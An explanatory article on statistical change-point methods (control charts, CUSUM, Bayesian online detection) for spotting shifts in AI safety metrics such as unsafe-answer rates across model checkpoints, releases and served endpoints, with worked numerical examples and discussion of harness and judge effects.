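# Change-point detection for AI safety metrics across model versions and checkpoints

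## What counts as a shift in a safety metric

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for finding change points, the moments in a series of measurements after which the data come from a different distribution. Some of the best-known methods come from factory quality control, where engineers had to decide whether a machine had gone out of adjustment or the day's parts were slightly worse by chance. Epidemiologists, seismologists and network operators now use them as well. Developers and outside testers of AI models face much the same decision when a safety metric changes. Safety metrics are measures of unwanted behaviour, such as the share of test prompts that get an unsafe answer, and repeated measurements rarely give the same value.

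Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 500 test prompts (2.0%), and its successor to 17 of 500 (3.4%). The successor may well be less safe, but the difference could also be due to chance. If both models had the same true rate of 2.7% and every answer were independent, their counts would still differ by seven or more in about one comparison in five. The difference could also come from changes to the test, such as using a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), replacing some of the questions, or having another model mark the answers.

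To choose between these explanations, a tester needs a baseline, meaning how the metric behaves when nothing has changed. Two results give a poor estimate of it. A longer series gives a better one, but how much better depends on the kind of series.

### Three kinds of series

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one step of its training. In a series of checkpoints, the training step serves as the time axis. The calendar date hardly matters, because researchers can test every copy in the same week with the same prompts and software. They usually have dozens of points and sometimes hundreds. Training deliberately changes the model at every step, so a flat baseline makes little sense, and the analyst looks for a jump or a bend in a curve that was already changing.

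A version is a model as released or served under a name, including later updates to it. Versions are ordered by release sequence or release date, the gaps between them are uneven, and a developer may offer only a few comparable points, perhaps a dozen over several years. Old versions also disappear. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, records that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API, the interface through which programs query a model, on April 20, 2026. Amazon's cloud service listed the model for another 143 days. Once the last host drops a closed model, outsiders can no longer test it or update its old scores.

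Repeated measurement of one served model most closely resembles factory monitoring. The time axis is clock time, nothing should change from one day to the next, and the number of points depends mostly on the budget. The 2025 monitoring study in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months, or roughly 2,900 measurement times per endpoint. It tracked the probabilities a model assigned to single tokens, which cost very little to collect, rather than a safety metric. Each measurement of an unsafe-answer rate requires hundreds of answers and a verdict on each, so a safety series of that length would cost far more.

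### What can move the number

The most obvious cause of a shift is a change in the model itself, which can happen without a new name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure work as reasons providers alter a served model, often without notice. Abraham and Bucknall put new training, distillation into a smaller model and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) in a "model layer". They surround this with a system layer of system prompts, safety classifiers, tools and routing rules, and a surface layer where, for instance, a company's chatbot and its API behave differently under one model name.

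Much of that outer machinery belongs to the harness, which is the software, system prompt, tools and settings around a model when someone tests or uses it. The harness can have a larger effect than most differences between models. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 attack cases three times each on models inside different agent harnesses. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in one harness, 23.8% in another and 12.6% in a third, while the standard deviation between repeat runs was about two or three percentage points.

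A tester also cannot correct for a new harness by subtracting a constant, because the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's. In the first of those harnesses, GLM-5.2 scored 54.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.0%. In the harness where GLM-5.2 fell to 23.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose to 65.4%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) also found opposite effects when it tested models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, using a harness that splits a task among several model calls and merges the results. Compared with a direct query on the same items, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points less safe and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points safer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models than for weaker ones. If that holds generally, safety scores become more sensitive to the harness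 as successive versions become more capable.

A score can also shift because the developer changed the test set. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5 (the safety report that accompanies a release) that its models had become nearly perfect on the standard set of disallowed requests, and that it would soon stop publishing those results in favour of a harder set. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5. Such changes are sensible, but each one breaks the series of comparable scores. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. It therefore prints fresh values for older models beside those for the new one. This helps a good deal, although the fresh values may describe later updates of the older models rather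 than the models as first launched.

The same questions can give different rates under different test procedures. Gringras asked the same items as multiple choice and as open questions, and measured safety moved by about 5 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to format alone. The rate also depends on the rule for counting a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The original researchers drew 392 responses per prompt for the higher-scoring method and picked the most harmful-looking one, but drew only one response per prompt for the other. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer on each try will yield at least one unsafe answer in 392 tries with probability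 0.98.

The judge, a model that scores another model's answers, is in my view of the evidence the source most likely to pass unnoticed.

Changing the judge can shift a safety metric even when the model under test stays the same. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same 190 conversation turns with identical instructions. GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of the turns as full compliance with the harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% that way.

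A fixed judge does not remove the problem, because its error rates can depend on whose answers it reads. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate of unsafe answers, TPR the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 0.46 and 0.60. When unsafe answers are rare, false flags weigh even more. Take the 500 prompts again, with a true rate of 2% for both models and a judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of the first model's safe answers and 1.6% of the successor's, the expected counts are 10 and 17: the whole gap, from a change in writing style perhaps.

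Safety judges have shown such drift in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell close to chance as the attack, the answering model and the topic varied. Another automated judge had already flagged all the labelled answers, so they over-represent hard cases, and accuracy on ordinary refusals should be better.

Metrics drawn from live traffic can also shift because users send different requests. Suppose 5% of requests are hostile, and the model answers 40% of those unsafely and everything else safely. The overall unsafe rate is 2%. If hostile requests grow to 8.5% of traffic, the rate rises to 3.4%, even though the model treats every kind of request as before. That may still be worth an alarm, but retraining the model is not the obvious remedy.

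### Known dates and unknown dates

A developer releases a new version on a known date, so comparing safety metrics before and after the release does not require a change-point method. An ordinary test for a difference between two rates is enough. OpenAI makes this kind of two-sample comparison when it describes a drop in GPT-6 Astra's score on hateful image requests, relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, as not statistically significant.

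Knowing when a metric shifted does not identify the cause, since several things often change on the same day. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added an instruction to its coding tool's system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and found an evaluation on which the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both the new model and its predecessor. The metric was coding quality, but the same confusion could arise with an unsafe-answer rate.

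Often the person measuring doesn't know when a change occurred. Abraham and Bucknall found that the API name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published those in its release notes, so a careful reader could have looked them up. This is harder elsewhere, since only two of the nine providers in the study explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in their notes, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they query is the one described in its safety report. Change-point detection is for these cases, where the analyst has to determine both whether a change occurred and when. Not knowing the date makes it harder to tell whether there was a change at all. A series of 100 weekly measurements has 99 places where a break could lie, and an analyst who picks the most striking one and then tests it as if the date had been fixed in advance will find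 breaks in pure noise far too often.

Whether the series is finished also matters. An analyst looking back at a finished series can use the data on both sides of a suspected break and revise its date later. An analyst watching a live series has only past data and must decide after each new point whether to raise an alarm or wait. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the live problem, treats the two as separate lines of research. Retrospective analysis mostly suits checkpoints and old releases, while a served model needs live detection.

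### Alarms, false alarms and delay

The statistician Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, also an author of the 2021 survey, argues that deployed language models need this live kind of monitoring, as a form of statistical process control. Her reasoning is that a good evaluation before release guarantees little afterwards: users change, the documents a system retrieves change, the provider updates the model, and attackers adapt. So the question "is this answer good?" gives way to "has the system's behaviour changed?" Her article is a position piece and reports no experiment, but it does supply a clean definition. Each interaction t yields a score Zₜ, for example 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A detection statistic Wₜ condenses all scores so far into one number, and the alarm time is

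τ = inf{ t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b },

which means the first moment at which the statistic exceeds a threshold b. In the simplest model the scores follow one distribution before an unknown time κ and another one after it.

A false alarm is a signal of change when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the signal. The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of observations before a signal. *CHASM* (2026), which presents a newer detection method, describes the aim as a high ARL while nothing has changed and a low ARL after a change.

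The same threshold sets both the false alarm rate and the detection delay, so reducing one increases the other. The simplest control chart plots a metric over time and triggers an investigation when a point crosses its limits. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the customary limits as three standard deviations either side of the mean. If the data follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside these limits by chance with probability 0.0027, which *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* converts into an average run length (ARL) of 1/0.0027, or about 370 points between false alarms. If the true mean rises by one standard deviation, the same arithmetic gives an average of about 44 points before the chart signals. Tightening the limits to two standard deviations cuts that delay to about 6 points but produces a false alarm every 22 points on average. For a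 team that measures weekly, the wider limits mean a delay of ten months and a false alarm every seven years, while the tighter limits mean a delay of six weeks and a false alarm every five months. NIST says no formula settles the choice, which depends on how much risk of a needless search the managers will accept.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the same tension with a subtler method and a much smaller shift. They simulate a series that shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the method signals 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would react sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. This is a single simulated series, so the 60-observation delay is only an example.

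An ARL is also an average, so false alarms can come much sooner. With an ARL of 370, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 points is still about 24%. A team that repeats a standard significance test at every look is in effect running a control chart, even if it doesn't intend to. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within m looks at level α can be as high as m times α. For twelve monthly tests at the 5% level, that upper limit is 60%, and if the months are independent, the chance is 46%.

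Independence is doubtful for live traffic because, as Xie points out, users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. She suggests looking for a change in how each score behaves given the past, which is harder to model than a fixed rate. She lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, or suspension of the affected feature as possible responses to an alarm. The right choice depends on what changed. Rolling back the model won't fix a judge that has started to mis-score its answers, and a team that has kept the old answers can check for that first by scoring them again.

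## Control charts and CUSUM

### Shewhart and weighted-average charts

A chart with limits at three standard deviations is a Shewhart chart, after the engineer Walter Shewhart, who set out the method in a 1931 book. For an unsafe-answer rate, the standard deviation follows from the rate itself. If a fraction p₀ of answers is unsafe while nothing has changed, and each batch holds n independent answers, the limits are

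p₀ ± 3 √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ),

where the square root is the standard error of one batch. With a baseline of 2% and batches of 500, the standard error is 0.63 percentage points and the limits are 0.12% and 3.88%. In counts, the chart signals at 20 or more unsafe answers, or at none. The successor model with 17 unsafe answers out of 500 would not set it off.

Small counts are skewed, so the usual false-alarm figures are only approximate. Under the normal approximation, a false alarm on the upper side occurs once in 740 batches, but the exact binomial calculation gives about once in 320. The lower limit detects improvement poorly. If the unsafe rate halved to 1%, a batch with no unsafe answers would occur only about once in 150 batches, so detecting the improvement would take years of weekly testing.

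A Shewhart chart also uses only the latest batch. If the rate rises to 4%, a batch of 500 crosses the upper limit with probability 0.53, and detection takes 1.9 batches on average, or about 940 answers. If the tester splits the same stream into batches of 100, the limit becomes seven unsafe answers. The average delay is still about 940 answers, but false alarms come every 24,000 answers instead of every 160,000. The smaller batches do worse because the chart does not combine evidence across batches.

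An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart keeps some memory. It plots

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the latest rate, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and z₀ is the baseline. With λ = 0.2 the latest batch counts for 20%, the one before for 16%, the one before that for 12.8%, and so on. Averaging smooths out chance variation, which allows narrower limits:

p₀ ± Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] ),

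where σ is the standard error of one batch and L sets the average run length. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* pairs λ = 0.2 with L = 2.938. For batches of 500 with a 2% baseline, that puts the upper limit at 2.37% for the first batch, 2.47% for the second, and 2.61% in the long run. Two batches in a row with 17 unsafe answers each would move the weighted average to 2.28% and then to 2.50%. The second batch raises an alarm, though neither would do so on a Shewhart chart.

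### How CUSUM adds up evidence

E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum) in 1954. It requires the probability of each possible result x before the change, p₀(x), and after it, p₁(x). The natural logarithm of their ratio, log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), is positive when x is more probable after the change and negative when it is less probable. The evidence that the change came at observation k is the sum of these log ratios from k to the latest observation.

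Nobody knows k, so CUSUM takes the starting point that gives the largest sum. This needs no search. Either the best starting point so far remains the best, and the new log ratio joins its sum, or that sum has fallen below zero, and a fresh start with the next observation does better than any earlier one. Hence

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)) ), with S₀ = 0,

and the chart signals when Sₜ reaches a threshold h.

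The reset at zero discards old evidence that the model was behaving normally. Without it, the sum would become large and negative over a year of normal behavior, and after a change it would have to climb back to zero before it could approach the threshold.

The last reset also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, works through an example of 20 points with a shift at the eleventh. No point lies three standard deviations from the mean, so a Shewhart chart gives no alarm, but CUSUM correctly signals at the thirteenth. The sum was last at zero at the seventh point, which dates the change to the eighth. That estimate is three points early because a few slightly high values before the shift had already lifted the sum above zero. Anyone comparing the estimated date with a provider's release notes should allow for such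 errors.

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM for streams without a known baseline. It subtracts the running mean and a small allowance from each value, adds up the results, and signals a change when the sum has risen a set amount above its lowest point.

### An unsafe-answer rate that rises from 2% to 4%

A tester can update a CUSUM after every answer and tune it to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. The figures that follow are calculated from the formulas and assume independent answers.

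An unsafe answer is twice as probable after the change, so it adds log(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 to the sum. A safe answer is slightly less probable, 96% against 98%, so it adds log(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206. About 34 safe answers cancel one unsafe answer, so the sum tends to climb when the true unsafe rate is above roughly 2.9%.

While the rate is 2%, the average step is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206, or about −0.0063, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the rate is 4%, the average step is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about +0.00793. This second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one:

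D = Σ p₁(x) log( p₁(x)/p₀(x) ).

It measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides on average. The two averages also show why the reset matters. After 10,000 answers from an unchanged model, a sum without resets would be near −63. If the model then degraded, the sum would take about 8,000 more answers to return to zero.

The threshold comes next. Setting h = log 10,000, about 9.21, guarantees an ARL of at least 10,000 answers. The proof uses a companion statistic, the Shiryaev-Roberts sum, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

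Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ), with R₀ = 0.

While nothing has changed, the ratio averages 1 (here 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.96/0.98), so R grows by one per answer on average. R is a sum of positive terms, and CUSUM is the log of the largest, so R is at least 10,000 when CUSUM reaches log 10,000. Reaching that level therefore takes at least 10,000 answers on average.

The delay is the height the sum has to climb divided by its average step:

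delay ≈ h / D = 9.21 / 0.00793 ≈ 1,160 answers.

Two corrections together shorten this slightly, to an average of about 1,070 answers. The floor at zero cancels any early dips, which subtracts about 125 answers, and the final unsafe answer usually carries the sum a little past the threshold, which adds about 30.

The guarantee itself is very loose. Bourazas gives an approximation for the ARL of a CUSUM on normal data, which the statistician David Siegmund derived. Its counterpart for this chart is

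ARL ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / 0.0063,

where b is the threshold plus about 0.23 for the overshoot. With h = 9.21 the result is roughly two million answers, some 200 times the guaranteed minimum. A tester who really wants a false alarm every 10,000 answers can set h at about 4, and the average delay then drops to around 410 answers. The bound is useful because it holds without any approximation, but in this example a tester who relied on it would wait more than twice as long as necessary.

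The same formula allows a fair comparison with the Shewhart chart on batches of 500, which raised a false alarm every 160,000 answers and needed 940 answers to detect the rise. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate needs about 750. The gain is modest because CUSUM's advantage grows as shifts get smaller, and a jump from 2% to 4% is large for a batch of 500, at more than three standard errors.

Since the threshold is a logarithm, extra protection against false alarms adds little delay. Multiplying the guaranteed ARL by ten adds log 10 / 0.00793, or about 290 answers. Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 3%, the chart tuned for 4% takes about 4,400 answers to signal. The chart is also slow to react to a catastrophe, because starting from zero it needs 14 unsafe answers in a row to reach the threshold of 9.21. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes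 that people often run a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM for this reason.

Testers who get their results in batches can use an equivalent form. For each batch of 500, they add the number of unsafe answers to the running total, subtract 14.4, reset the total to zero if it is negative, and signal if it reaches 12.9. Batches with 20 unsafe answers each, a rate of 4%, would trigger a signal at the third batch.

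### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Xie and colleagues give a theorem that, as the permitted false-alarm rate shrinks, no procedure can have an average delay below log(ARL)/D, to first order, and that CUSUM attains this limit.

Gary Lorden had proved a result of this kind in 1971. He judged a chart by its worst case, the longest average delay over every possible change date and every possible run of data before the change. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this as a delay guaranteed regardless of the earlier data. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the earlier data leave the sum at zero at the time of the change. Lorden showed that, to first order, no chart with the same ARL has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM as the required ARL grows without limit. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, and *State-of-the-Art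 in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) states that his result holds for any ARL above 1.

The best chart depends on the criterion. A tester may care more about the average delay than the worst one, but no single procedure minimises the average delay for every change date. Xie and colleagues report that the Shewhart chart is optimal for catching a change on the observation where it happens. It would suit a monitor for sudden, severe failures, where a delay of even one batch is harmful.

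The theorems also assume that the tester knows both distributions and that observations are independent. Nobody knows in advance how unsafe a changed model will be, so in practice the tester chooses p₁ to reflect the smallest rise worth an alarm. The 3% case above shows what happens when p₁ is chosen badly. The baseline p₀ is harder to handle because an error in it causes false alarms as well as delays.

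Dependence between observations can do even more harm. Bourazas reports that a CUSUM with a nominal ARL of 200 has an actual ARL of 38 when consecutive values have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of −0.5, the ARL rises to 743, which makes the chart slow to detect changes. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to baseline data and chart the prediction errors, which should be roughly independent. Unsafe answers that cluster on certain prompts also violate the independence assumption, since 500 answers then carry less information than 500 independent ones.

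A team led from the US Food and Drug Administration has tested how well the theory holds for AI model performance, though on medical classifiers rather than safety metrics. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues simulated a classifier whose daily AUC, a score for how well it separates two classes, fell from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations. Over 1,000 runs, the average delays were within 10% of theory, but false alarms were much more frequent than normally distributed data would produce. With h = 4 and k = 1, in units of standard deviations, they came every 1,038 days, compared with every 8,197 days on simulated normal data with the same mean and standard deviation. Skewed AUC values could explain the gap, since false alarms depend on rare extreme runs and delays depend mostly on the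 average. The same would apply to unsafe-answer counts, so a team should simulate a chart's false-alarm rate with its own data before relying on a published table.

### One point per release

A released version usually gets one score per test, so the release itself becomes the observation. For roughly normal scores, the tester first converts each score to yₜ = (xₜ − μ₀)/σ, its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. If the chart targets a rise of δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(yₜ − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives the version in most handbooks,

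Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k ), with k = δ/2,

and a second, mirrored sum watches for falls. The usual choice k = 0.5 targets a shift of one standard deviation.

The table gives average run lengths for such charts. The Shewhart, EWMA and head-start CUSUM rows come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and the other CUSUM rows come from tables published by the statistics-software company SAS. The conversion to years assumes six releases a year, close to the pace of releases under the API name deepseek-chat (ten in nineteen months). For a developer with three comparable releases a year, the times in years double.

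| Chart (two-sided) | Releases to a false alarm | Releases to flag a one-deviation shift | Releases to flag a two-deviation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, three-sigma limits | 370 (62 years) | 43.9 (7.3 years) | 6.3 (1 year) |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | 465 (78 years) | 10.4 (1.7 years) | 3.7 (7 months) |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 (78 years) | 10.4 (1.7 years) | 4.0 (8 months) |
| The same with a head start | 430 (72 years) | 6.4 (1.1 years) | 2.4 (5 months) |
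| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4 | 168 (28 years) | 8.4 (1.4 years) | 3.3 (7 months) |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 3 | 59 (10 years) | 6.4 (1.1 years) | 2.7 (5 months) |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 2 | 19 (3 years) | 4.4 (9 months) | 2.0 (4 months) |

The usual settings suit a factory that measures every hour. With six releases a year, a developer using them would get one false alarm in 78 years but need 20 months to detect a real shift. A threshold of 2 or 3 makes more sense if the team accepts a needless investigation every few years. At these lower thresholds, CUSUM has less of an advantage over a Shewhart chart. At a similar false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart with two-sigma limits takes about 6 releases to flag a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 4.4 for CUSUM with h = 2. Both take two releases to flag a shift of two standard deviations.

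The head start speeds up detection with little drawback when a change is most likely at the beginning. The sum starts at h/2 instead of zero, so early bad results trigger an alarm sooner, while a run of good ones soon brings the sum down to where it would have been without the head start. For h = 5, this cuts the delay for a one-deviation shift by 39% and the ARL by about 8%. It suits the first days after a launch, when a team starts daily tests on a newly served model.

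The size of one standard deviation depends on the test. If sampling error were the only source of variation, then with 500 prompts and a baseline of 2%, a one-deviation shift would be a rise to 2.6% and a two-deviation shift a rise to 3.3%. Testers can't get more releases, but they can usually run more prompts on each. Running 2,000 prompts halves the standard error, so the rise to 2.6% becomes a two-deviation shift, and the CUSUM with h = 4 detects it after about three releases instead of eight. Extra prompts help only to the extent that sampling error is the main source of variation, because they don't reduce differences between versions that have other causes.

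A chart across releases may also be the wrong tool. Every row in the table assumes a shift that persists. If one release is worse and the next repairs it, accumulating past results with CUSUM helps little, and it is better to compare the two versions directly on a large test set. CUSUM does better with a small, lasting deterioration, where each release looks acceptable compared with the previous one but all are worse than the old baseline.

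### A baseline from a handful of versions

All these figures are for a known baseline mean and standard deviation. *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (Jones-Farmer, Champ and Rigdon, 2004) points out that analysts generally evaluate CUSUM as if these values were known, although users rarely know them and substitute estimates.

If a team has four earlier versions, the mean of their scores has a standard error of half a standard deviation, so the estimated baseline is off by at least that much in about one case in three. An error of half a deviation makes an unchanged series look as if it has shifted by that amount. For a shift of that size, SAS lists an ARL of 26.6 with k = 0.5 and h = 4, compared with 168 when the baseline is correct. At six releases a year, false alarms then come about every four years instead of every 28. If the baseline is too high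 by half a deviation, a real rise of one deviation looks like half a deviation, and the chart takes about 27 releases to flag it instead of 8.

The standard deviation is even harder to estimate from so few scores. With five versions and normally distributed scores, about one baseline in six gives an estimate below 0.6 times the true value. Limits set at three estimated standard deviations are then within 1.8 true standard deviations of the mean, and a Shewhart chart gives a false alarm at least once every 14 releases on average, instead of once every 370. About one baseline in ten gives an estimate more than 1.4 times the true value. The chart then takes over 1,400 releases on average to flag a shift of one standard deviation, so in practice it never does. The team can't tell from its five scores which of these charts it has.

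The effect of estimation error on the ARL shrinks slowly as the baseline grows. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, simulated charts with a target ARL of 200. The standard deviation of the Shewhart chart's ARL across baselines was 1,362 with 50 single measurements per baseline and 66 with 100 batches of five measurements each. Estimation error affected the Shewhart chart most and the EWMA chart least. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimation error still had a substantial effect on the CUSUM chart's ARL with 1,000 baseline observations.

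A standard deviation of 1,362 around a target of 200 means that a few baselines with very wide limits produce extremely long run lengths, which pull up the average. The average run length can therefore look acceptable while many individual charts raise false alarms early, a danger that *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also notes. Gandy and Kvaløy show that adjusting the threshold to bring the average back to its target can increase the number of charts with short run lengths.

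One method sets a threshold that gives the desired average run length (ARL), or a longer one, for 90% of baselines. It resamples the baseline data many times (the bootstrap), measures how far the resulting charts would miss the target ARL, and sets the threshold to cover most of the misses. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* applies this method to an EWMA chart with 100 baseline observations, which raises the multiplier L from 2.938 to 3.384. The extra detection delay is small with a baseline of that size, but not with a short one. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) finds that, for charts that track variance, avoiding false alarms with fewer than 50 baseline samples means detecting small changes late. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which studies a CUSUM for short production runs,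 recommends at least 100 baseline batches for a firm false-alarm guarantee. If each model release counts as one batch, a developer with six releases a year would need almost 17 years to collect that baseline.

Control charts suit a served model much better, since daily tests supply 100 baseline points in a little over three months. But the baseline still has to be large enough. Suppose the earlier CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 4% took its baseline from a single batch of 500 answers, 10 of them unsafe. A model whose true rate was 3% all along would produce 10 or fewer unsafe answers in about one batch in nine. For that model, the chart would raise a false alarm after about 4,400 answers, instead of the two million its owner expected.

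For releases, two ways around the shortage of data remain. Gandy and Kvaløy mention self-starting charts, which keep updating the baseline as new observations arrive. These can start with very few points, but an early shift will contaminate the baseline. The second way is to chart against a tolerance instead of an estimate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* does this for the diameter of holes in surgical tables. With no reliable history, it uses the mean and standard deviation that would just satisfy the specification as the baseline. A developer could likewise fix 2% as the highest unsafe-answer rate it accepts and run a CUSUM from the first release. An alarm would then be evidence that the rate is above 2%, whether or not it has changed.

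## Bayesian and betting-based detectors

A CUSUM chart needs a baseline rate and a target rate before the first observation, and a developer with five versions of a model knows neither very well. Bayesian online change-point detection estimates the rates as data arrive and outputs a probability of change instead of an alarm. The simplest betting-based tests still need a baseline, but they limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, which no CUSUM chart does.

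### Run lengths and the hazard rate

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide a series into runs, within which every observation comes from the same distribution. Each change point starts a new run, with parameters unrelated to those of the previous one. The run length rₜ is the number of observations in the current run after observation t. It can't be observed directly, so the method keeps a probability for each possible value. Fearnhead and Liu derived the same calculation independently, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

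The method requires a hazard rate H, the probability, before seeing any data, that a run ends at a given step. If H is constant at 1/λ, runs last λ observations on average, and a long run is no more likely to end at the next step than a short one. In their examples, Adams and MacKay set λ by hand to 250 for daily stock returns and 1,000 for weekly counts of coal-mine disasters.

The other ingredient is the predictive probability πₜ(r), the probability of the new observation xₜ given the r observations already in the run. The predictive distribution is narrow after a long, steady run and wide at run length zero, where it depends only on the prior.

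Each new observation then updates all run lengths in two lines:

P(rₜ = r + 1, x₁…xₜ) = P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) × πₜ(r) × (1 − H)

P(rₜ = 0, x₁…xₜ) = Σᵣ P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁…xₜ₋₁) × πₜ(r) × H

The first line covers the case where the run continues and its length grows by one. The second covers the case where the run ends, and adds up the probability over every length the run could have had. Dividing each result by the total of all the results gives the probability of each run length.

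With a constant hazard, the second line always makes the probability of run length zero exactly H, whatever the data, because a run length of zero means that the old run ended *after* xₜ. A plot of this probability is therefore flat even when a change occurs. Evidence that xₜ itself belongs to a new run appears at rₜ = 1.

For counts of unsafe answers, the usual predictive probability is the beta-binomial. The tester describes the plausible rates with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which works like having already seen a unsafe answers and b safe ones. If the current run holds S unsafe answers out of N, the distribution becomes Beta(a + S, b + N − S), and the probability of k unsafe answers among the next n is

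π = C(n, k) × B(a + S + k, b + N − S + n − k) / B(a + S, b + N − S),

where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient and B is the beta function. The only things to store for each run length are the two totals.

### Six versions and two hazard rates

This example uses an invented series of six versions, each tested on 500 prompts, with 10, 12, 9, 11, 8 and 20 unsafe answers. The prior is Beta(2, 98), which has a mean of 2% and puts most of its weight on rates between 0.2% and 5.5%. All results below are worked calculations.

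If the first five versions form one run, with 50 unsafe answers in 2,500, the probability of getting exactly 20 in the sixth is 0.32%. If the sixth version starts a new run, the probability is 1.54%. The result is therefore 4.8 times as probable after a change. The hazard rate determines how far that goes:

| Hazard rate | No change so far | Latest change at versions 2 to 5 | Change at version 6 |
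|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 in 5 | 29% | 17% | 54% |

(These figures leave aside the possibility of a further change after version 6, which is what dividing P(r₆ = 1) by 1 − H does.)

Multiplying the prior odds of a change at version 6 by 4.8 gives nearly the same answers. With a hazard of 1 in 50, the odds start at 1 to 49 and end at about 1 to 10. With a hazard of 1 in 5, they start at 1 to 4 and end a little better than even. One doubled count out of 500 is not much evidence, so two testers who disagree about how often versions change will still disagree after seeing it. An ordinary one-sided test of the sixth version against the other five gives a p-value of just under 1%, which is easy to misread as near-certainty that a change occurred.

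More data narrow the gap slowly. If a seventh version also gives 20 unsafe answers, the probability that the current run began at version 6 rises to 38% under the lower hazard and 77% under the higher one.

The prior on the rates matters at least as much, and it is easier to get wrong. Suppose the tester, trying to be neutral, treats every unsafe rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under a new run, each count from 0 to 500 then has the same probability, 0.2%. Under the old run, 20 unsafe answers have a probability of 0.38%, so the doubled count becomes evidence *against* a change. With a hazard of 1 in 5, the probability of a change at version 6 falls from 20% before the test to about 12% after it. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) reports the same failure in simulation, where the Bayesian scheme found no change points with a standard non-informative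 prior. With an informative prior, some settings beat a non-Bayesian method on both false positives and speed.

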